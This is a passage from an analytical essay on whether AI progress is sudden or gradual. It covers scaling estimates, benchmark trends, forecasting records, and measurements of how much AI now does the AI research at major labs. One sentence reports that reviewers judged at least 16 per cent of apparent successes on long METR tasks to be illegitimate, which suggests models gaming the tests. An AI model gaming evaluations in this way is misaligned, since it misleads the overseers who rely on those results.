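Meta's Llama 3.1 models are a fairly clean example because Meta trained all three sizes on roughly the same amount of text, so training compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The scores come from Epoch AI's index.

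| Size of model | Index score | Increase in compute | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 115.4 | | |
| 70 billion | 125.5 | 8.8 times (3.1 doublings) | 3.2 |
| 405 billion | 129.0 | 5.8 times (2.5 doublings) | 1.4 |

We can estimate how much of the human range this covers from two AI models that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab matched with groups of people. Skilled generalists perform just below Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scores 126.5 on the index, and experts perform level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.6. Closing that gap of about 18 points takes between five and six doublings at 3.2 points per doubling, or thirteen at 1.4 points. A developer who relied on scale alone would have to spend between 50 and 9,000 times as much to raise a model from the generalist level to the expert level.

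These figures are very rough. The smallest Llama's index score could plausibly be anywhere from 104 to 121. Developers also normally increase the amount of training text along with the size of the model, which makes better use of the compute. But Good's claim requires a single doubling to take a machine from ordinary ability to far beyond any person, so the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for his claim to hold.

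Better methods have produced gains that doubling the cost could not. In March 2025, eight months after the largest Llama 3.1 model came out, Google released Gemma 3, which scored slightly higher with 27 billion adjustable numbers instead of 405 billion. In April 2026, a small model from Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, scored 145.0, about level with the model that marks expert ability. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion numbers for each word, so it does less than a hundredth of the arithmetic per word that the largest Llama does. However, it tends to write many more words before answering, which offsets some of that reduction. Small models also often learn from the outputs of larger ones.

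Good was partly right, because an expert-level machine can cost no more than an ordinary one. But the saving came from nearly two years of research, and doubling the budget for an existing design would not have produced it.

### Far ahead and far behind

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that one number can describe both a person and a machine. To get a sensible order of human groups, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to leave out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple visual puzzles. With those 8 included, average people ranked above experts. The Lab had scores for average people mainly on tests that are easy for people and hard for machines, and for experts mainly on difficult science, so its statistical model gave average people very high ability estimates.

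Its later analysis, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaced the single number with four. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, and roughly level with skilled generalists at long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed average people but were still below experts.

The science result partly reflects how much the tests reward broad recall. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81 per cent and people with doctorates in the subject scored 43 per cent. Few chemists remember all of chemistry, and they don't need to in order to do research. The results for people are also uncertain, because the Lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker. Four of its ten statistical runs placed the human groups differently.

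The puzzle result may already be out of date. The Lab expected models to reach expert level on abstract puzzles in spring 2027, but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The puzzle measure is based largely on the ARC-AGI series of tests, of which ARC-AGI-3 is the latest.

Models still do worse at open-ended work than their test scores suggest. *Our latest work* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in November, Epoch AI staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard they expect of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the index. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) described a test, based on a complex board game, which suggested that models struggle to improve at a task by attempting it repeatedly.

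So in the same autumn, AI was settling famous conjectures and falling short at a research institute's everyday work. This makes it hard to say when machines reached human level. The best chess program passed the best human player in 2006, and the best Go program did the same in 2017. In 2026, AI began to solve mathematical problems that no person had been able to solve, but it still can't match people at some ordinary office tasks. We could choose any of these dates, and they already span twenty years.

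The choice greatly affects what seems to happen next. Suppose intelligence consists of five abilities, the best people score 100 on each, and machines gain 10 points a year on all of them.

| Ability | Machine's score now | Years until it matches the best people | Score after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 180 |
| Second | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Third | 60 | 4 | 140 |
| Fourth | 40 | 6 | 120 |
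| Fifth | 20 | 8 | 100 |

If "human level" means matching people at everything, machines reach it in year eight. By then they are far better than people at most things, so an observer who had waited for that moment would say they had gone from human level to well past it instantly, even though no ability had ever improved faster than before.

Turing and Good may turn out to be right in one sense. Today's models are already far better than any person at some things, so the first machine that can do everything a person can will probably be far better than any person at much of it. But this would follow from uneven progress, so it wouldn't require the range of human ability to be narrow and wouldn't be evidence of a discontinuity.

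### Has overall progress jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) examined how often technologies jump, using 38 trends that ranged from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Ten events clearly advanced at least one trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for instance, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in speed for short messages, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy for a given weight.

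About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. That share is much too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even in this selection, only about one in seventy new data points was a large jump.

Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump can depend entirely on the trend we expected. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years early if we assume ships grew at a steady percentage rate. But warships of the time had been growing at an increasing rate, roughly along a hyperbolic curve, and by that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

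Gradual improvement can also produce a large jump. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the record speed for crossing the ocean about 350 years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed didn't affect the record until one could cover the whole distance. The number of jobs that machines can do alone could jump in the same way if the lack of a single ability, such as learning from experience, is keeping machines from doing many of those jobs.

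The survey found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found no such jump for AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) calls the arrival of these networks in 2012 a discontinuity. The two use different standards. AlexNet scored well above the trend but was only a few years ahead of it, and the contest was just two years old, which isn't long enough to establish much of a trend.

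The clearest recent candidate for an acceleration in AI progress is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described progress best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

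The best models had been gaining 6 points a year on the index. OpenAI's o1-mini then raised the record from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 in September. This initial jump was slightly more than a year of progress in under three months, so the new models arrived a little less than a year early. By AI Impacts' standards, that is far too small to count as a discontinuity.

The faster climb since then has mattered more. The record has risen by 14 points a year, reaching 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On the old trend it would have been about 142 by then and would not have reached 162.5 until late 2029. That put AI about three and a half years ahead of the old trend, but most of the lead built up gradually over two years.

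The other widely used measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It originally found that this length doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's latest estimate for the period since 2023 is a doubling every 129 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. The plausible range is 104 to 158 days, so even the slowest plausible rate is clearly faster than the original trend.

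Forecasters have underestimated recent progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction that, by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete would be ones that take a person about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of less than 15. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already about 12 hours. Measurements this high are unreliable, however, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. Reviewers also judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

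Some critics doubt that progress has sped up. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, as with IQ, equal steps on Epoch AI's index need not be equal steps in ability. People also design benchmarks with current models in mind, which may be why the index and METR's measure started rising faster at the same time.

This is a good reason not to treat the two measures as independent. Both also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. That is weak evidence, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, but it is consistent with the faster trend being confined to certain kinds of work.

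*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers a wider set of abilities and finds no sign of a change in pace. It uses 16,108 questions rated for how much of each ability they require, and the best models' scores rise along nearly straight lines. But the study includes only 21 models, none of them Anthropic's, and tests them only on text. Its difficulty ratings stop at level 5, which the best models have now passed on every ability. This makes the study least accurate for the newest models, where an acceleration should be clearest.

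The faster trend may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* accepts that the trend is real but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small part of their computing power. The index showed no slowdown by the middle of 2026. The record rose at about 15 points a year between September 2024 and August 2025 and at the same rate over the following ten months.

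## What happens when AI does AI research

Good pictured the feedback loop starting with a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work, and Minsky with a program that understood how it solved problems. AI companies began handing research over to AI before either existed. They did this gradually, starting with programs that suggested code for an engineer to copy and paste, so the loop has no clear starting date.

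*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes two views of AI's role in AI research. Some observers expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The sceptics have a point, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. But AI companies have handed far more of their research work to AI since the workshop, and they have begun to publish measurements of it.

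### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the longest series of figures on how much of its code AI writes. Before it launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into its products, according to the website VibeCodeHQ. The share passed 80 per cent in May 2026. It was over 90 per cent in September, according to Anthropic's securities filing.

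The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The securities filing gives a figure of over 45 times for the third quarter. Even if the two figures don't count exactly the same thing, a more than fivefold rise between neighbouring quarters suggests that code volume is a very poor measure of research.

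Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not judge accurately who led a piece of work. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's success rate rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

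OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than total human working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 for top users. These figures measure what goes into the research, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a full agent-workday to the total.

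For the September report, OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of tasks that researchers had given to agents, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need for them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

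In a second *Research acceleration* report, from November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users.

A success rate of 46 per cent saves less time than it seems to. Suppose each task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to redo every failed task from scratch. At 46 per cent, the average task takes the researcher about 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. At 79 per cent it goes 2.7 times as fast, and at 25 per cent only 1.1 times. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so that figure doesn't mean agents could do 46 per cent of all the researchers' work.

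At Google DeepMind, AI made 91.3 per cent of code changes as of September, according to Huxiu. But only 11.9 per cent of the changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the work or rewrote important parts. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

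Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes a podcast interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is much less than a machine improving itself alone. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports that agents now control an undisclosed share of the lab's computing power and run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. Kavukcuoglu said in the same interview that full self-improvement was still far away.

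The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without extra help, and AI may be providing just enough to keep it steady. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. The October report also covered an earlier period, and agents may have become more useful since. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and a company promoting new models has an obvious reason to describe them this way, so the October figures are better evidence.

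### Can researchers tell whether AI speeds them up?

METR's 2025 randomised trial is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened the work by 20 per cent.

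Randomising tasks was a strong design because the same people worked both with and without AI. But the study had only 16 participants, and they knew their projects so well that AI could add little. It also used tools from early 2025, before the large changes at the AI companies.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, more developers and lower pay, and described the new data in its *February 2026 progress report*. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true effect was probably larger, because some developers kept tasks out of the experiment that they no longer wanted to do without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, leaving them out would make AI look less useful than it was.

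Staff surveys at AI companies show much larger gains. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its staff, and the median estimate was that its best model let them produce about four times as much. METR's (2026) objections to an earlier Anthropic survey included its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

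However, an error as large as the one in METR's trial wouldn't fully explain the estimate by Anthropic's staff that their output has risen fourfold. The developers in the trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, their output has still risen about 2.7-fold. But they may overestimate by more, and some of the extra output may be work nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

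### How automating most of the work can change little

A company can automate a large share of its research and still speed up only slightly. Suppose a project takes one year without AI. AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so the speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

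| Share of the work automated (p) | AI is twice as fast | AI is ten times as fast | AI takes almost no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | No limit |

If AI takes over 26 per cent of the work and does it instantly, the whole project goes only 1.35 times as fast. The maximum speedup is tenfold at 90 per cent and a hundredfold at 99 per cent. If AI does 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast as people would, the tenth left to people takes up more than half of the total time. OpenAI says the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks in its own research.

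None of the companies' percentages measures p exactly. In the formula, p is a share of the time the research would take without AI, and it should include only work that other work has to wait for. If someone writes documentation during a three-month training run, automating the documentation doesn't make the next model arrive any sooner.

The share of code that AI writes can be especially misleading. Suppose researchers spend 30 per cent of their time writing code and AI takes over 90 per cent of that work. Then p is 0.27, and the speed-up can't exceed 1.37. If reviewing the AI's code takes a third of the time saved, the speed-up falls to 1.22. If we took Google DeepMind's figure of 11.9 per cent for nearly autonomous changes as p, the limit would be 1.14, which would be hard to see in an index that was already rising quickly.

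The formula can also underestimate the benefit, because it assumes that people use AI to do the same work as before. AI can make new kinds of work worthwhile, such as running an experiment that nobody previously had time to set up. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase isn't clear evidence that agents were responsible.

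### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains how METR reached this figure. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They then used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly models had been improving since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

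| How METR measured the change in pace | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's rise may look too steep because the index scored its earlier models too low. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. On Epoch AI's public index, the record score rose no faster in the ten months to June 2026 than in the year before. Anthropic could have sped up without making the record rise faster, for example by catching up with a competitor, so its rate of improvement is a less reliable guide to the whole field than the record is.

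METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that one of the simpler explanations, faster growth in training compute, didn't account for the change. When an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, did unusually well, *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that the company might have trained it with more compute than the trend implied, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to trend.

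Other explanations remain possible. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a ten-billion-dollar industry that pays experts to design practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Much of the recent progress could come from buying more of these tasks, although agents increasingly help to make them. Anthropic also had a financial interest in appearing to accelerate because it was about to go public.

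Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other developers. The published measurements also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so progress on vaguer work may have been slower. A moderate acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but the published evidence can't establish that it is as large as twofold or that AI caused most of it.

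As a rough check, if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The formula then requires p to be at least 0.42, even if AI's part takes no time. That is well above the 26 per cent of research that Anthropic says Claude led, though the two figures may be consistent because Claude probably also saves time on work that people lead. Relying on the 26 per cent would still underestimate the effect METR found, and relying on the 90 per cent of code would greatly overestimate it.

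### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the doubling implies a much larger change in how fast people work. AI has sped up the search for better methods but not the growth of compute. If compute growth supplied between a third and a half of the earlier progress, methods would now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain.

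The search also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes computing power matters as much as labour, so progress depends on the square root of labour. To find methods at 2 to 3 times the rate, researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

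The estimate is very sensitive to the assumption about labour. The range before the final adjustment is 3 to 5 if labour has two-thirds of the weight and experiments one-third, but 8 to 27 if the weights are reversed. A tenfold speed-up of labour would also require AI to do at least 90 per cent of the researchers' work almost instantly. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, so Anthropic would have to be far ahead of OpenAI for this to be right. The agreement with the staff's own estimate is weak evidence, because the developers in METR's trial judged their own speed so badly.

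Cotra has stronger support for the claim that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold it set for itself. The company's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. In its securities filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

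### Steady acceleration or a late jump?

The same formula that explains why automation has had a small effect so far also allows for a very large effect later. Suppose AI works a hundred times as fast as people and takes over another tenth of the original work every year. After five years, research goes about twice as fast as at the start, and after nine years about nine times as fast. In the tenth year AI takes over the last tenth of the work, and research goes a hundred times as fast, which is enough to make more than eight years of progress at the original pace in a month.

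This is the best current argument for what the pioneers expected. It explains how the loop could run for years with little visible effect and then produce something like Good's intelligence explosion. It doesn't require a machine to suddenly become more intelligent, because the machine only has to learn the last few tasks that people still do.

However, the steep rise depends on AI automating the last tenth of the work as easily as the earlier tenths. The tasks that remain longest are likely to be the hardest, so AI might instead automate half of the remaining work each year. The table compares these two paths, starting when people still do half of the work, and assumes that AI's part takes no time.

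| Year | Human share if it halves every year | Speed-up | Human share if it falls by 12.5 points every year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 25% | 4 | 37.5% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 8 | 25% | 4 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 16 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 32 | 0 | No limit |

If the human share of research work halves every year, the speed-up doubles every year, which is very fast but regular. If the share instead falls by the same number of percentage points every year, progress looks slower for three years and then jumps. The rate of acceleration today is therefore not a sign of whether a jump is coming.

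The jump also disappears if some of the work can't go faster. For example, if a tenth of the original time is spent waiting for training runs, p can't rise above 0.9 and the speed-up can't exceed ten. Even in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, which The Decoder describes, the available computing power limits the pace.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that full self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. Cotra reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that each acceleration leads to another. But METR measured only one change in pace, which can't show whether accelerations compound. If Anthropic's models are still improving at about twice the old rate in late 2027, AI will have provided a single lasting boost. A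 rise to four times the old rate would be much better evidence of compounding.

To distinguish steady acceleration from the approach to a jump, companies would also have to measure how much of the time between one model and the next still depends on people, and what people spend that time on. If the human share keeps falling by a similar fraction with each model, that points to steady acceleration, and if it stops falling, that points to a limit. A sign of an approaching jump would be a share that keeps falling by a similar number of percentage points as it nears zero, with no fixed delays remaining.

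They could also test the effect on research speed directly by randomly assigning projects to teams that use either the newest model or one from a year earlier. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that put developers off METR's second experiment. If the newer model saved much more time on whole projects than its scores on separate tasks suggested, it would probably have removed a bottleneck.

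Until such data exist, the success rates on the weakest tasks are the most useful published figures. If every research task became automatable at about the same time, people would have little left to do and research would speed up abruptly. OpenAI's results are far from that, with 79 per cent success at monitoring training runs, 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models and hardly any planning by agents. While the gaps remain this wide, AI will probably take over the remaining tasks one after another. A rapid rise in the 25 per cent figure, together with agents doing much more of the planning, would be a stronger warning of an abrupt speed-up than any further rise in the share of code that AI writes.

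## How much weight today's discontinuity arguments deserve

Muehlhauser began his history of AI forecasting because he kept encountering the claim that AI has always been over-hyped, so today's projections are probably too optimistic. Good expected an intelligence explosion by 1978 and later predicted an ultraintelligent machine by about 1994, but neither came. Whether those failures should lower anyone's confidence today depends on which part of his reasoning was wrong.

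### What a missed date can show

The conditional forecast on its own is that if people build a machine that designs machines better than they can, an intelligence explosion will follow. Someone in 1965 might have given this forecast a 50% chance of being true, and given such a machine a 50% chance of arriving before 2001. We can represent those beliefs as 200 equally likely histories.

| What happens before 2001 | Histories where the conditional forecast is true | Histories where it is false |
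|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the machine | 50 | 50 |
| Somebody builds it and an explosion follows | 50 | 0 |
| Somebody builds it and no explosion follows | 0 | 50 |

Suppose this person wakes up in 2001 and learns only that there has been no explosion. That rules out the second row and leaves 150 histories. The conditional forecast is true in 50 of them, so the person's belief in it falls from a half to a third. The person then learns that nobody built the machine. Only the first row is left, and belief goes back to a half, because without the machine there would have been no explosion whether or not the forecast was true.

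This assumes that the difficulty of building the machine is unrelated to what it would do afterwards, which may be wrong. Suppose intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to engineer. If it is easy, the machine has a 60 per cent chance of arriving before 2001, and the conditional forecast has a 70 per cent chance of being true. If it is hard, those chances are 10 and 40 per cent. The machine's failure to arrive by 2001 then lowers belief in the conditional forecast only slightly, from 55 per cent to 49.

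The missed date counts far more heavily against the way Good chose his dates. Suppose we think his method is equally likely to be a good one, which gets the date right 80 per cent of the time, or a bad one, which gets it right 20 per cent of the time. After one miss, the chance that the method is good drops to 20 per cent. A second, independent miss would lower it to about 6 per cent.

None of this supports the conditional forecast. It has not been refuted because nobody could test it, so it deserves only as much belief as the arguments for it justify. Testing is starting to become possible now that AI does part of the work of AI research, because a weaker version of Good's condition already holds and people can measure the results.

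### Lessons from other famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. Experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Good's forecasts fit this pattern closely, since his central dates were always 16 to 24 years away. Turing's forecast of fifty years and Solomonoff's wide ranges don't fit it.

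Armstrong and colleagues think such dates are unreliable because experts judge well mainly when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, and AI forecasters had to wait decades for feedback. They suggest trusting an explicit model over the judgement of the person who built it. Their best example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose model of steadily improving computers was good but who judged his own results poorly. In 1999 he published a long list of predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers judged about 42 per cent of them true or weakly true, which is impressive for such specific claims, but an assessment that Kurzweil commissioned put the figure at 102 out of 108.

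Solomonoff was the only one of the four pioneers with a proper model, and his forecast for the price of brain-equivalent hardware proved nearly right forty years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, credits other hardware-based predictions with a surprisingly good record. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Moravec's record is more mixed, because he predicted 2010 in 1988 and 2040 in 1999. Solomonoff's model also predicted infinite growth on any budget. The main advantage of a model over a hunch is that other people can find the faulty part and replace it.

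Another useful distinction in the paper is between grind, which is work that enough effort and money will reliably finish, and insight, which requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Turing's typists and Good's budget were both estimates of grind. Solomonoff kept the two apart, allowing up to fifty years for the theory and calculating only what would come after it. Armstrong and colleagues chose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. AI helped to find a proof in November 2026. If developers can get insights by applying computing power, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem, insight becomes a kind of grind and forecasting gets easier. So far this approach has worked best in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

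They also propose imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the prediction would still hold. The prediction that computer prices would keep falling passes this test, because so many separate technologies have continued the trend. Predicted dates for human-level AI do much worse. Researchers trained the first very successful neural networks on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Without the video game market, suitable hardware might have arrived years later, and no forecaster in 1965 could have known about that market.

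A forecaster's reputation is little help in judging a forecast. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 came from people who had built computers and had divided the problem sensibly, while Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in the field. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a reasonable reader at the time would have trusted Dartmouth over Dreyfus and been wrong. So the fame of Turing and Good adds very little to their arguments, and the same is true of a modern forecaster's job at an AI company.

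However, the paper's evidence of unreliability concerns dates. It classes conditional forecasts separately, as "scenarios", and has no comparable record for them. Many would be impossible to score anyway. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives vague wording and missing confidence levels as two of the main reasons why we can learn so little from old forecasts. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is an excellent result if they claimed to be 50 per cent sure and a terrible one if they claimed 90. Turing's "not long" and Minsky's "rapid" include neither a number nor a confidence level.

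### Have recent forecasters been too bold?

Discounting bold claims about AI because of the failed predictions of the 1960s would mostly have made forecasts worse in 2025. Many researchers had learned to discount such claims. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures.

At the start of that year, 421 people forecast how AI would stand at the end of it, and Epoch AI analysed the results.

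| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
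| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that with the right one they would still have guessed only about $19 billion.

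Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most other people were further off. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, but it happened 28 years sooner. Todd, who had a reputation for believing the hype, had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

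Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts were off by much less than Good's. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

How much we discount a claim should depend on what it is about, so we shouldn't replace the old rule with its opposite. Prieto (2023) looked at 69 settled questions from a forecasting contest that began in 2019, in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and they showed no overall bias. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Claims about test scores a year or two ahead have needed hardly any discount, while claims about the whole economy have earned much less trust.

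Progress can also beat forecasts without being discontinuous. Todd's early forecasts were too slow because he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He would have done better by extending the newer trend. Recent underestimates are a good reason to trust trends more, but they provide little evidence about whether the trend will break, which is the claim made in the strongest discontinuity arguments.

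### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed of these arguments is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its supporting paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, then estimates how long each later step would take people working without AI on fixed hardware, and how much AI would speed up the work.

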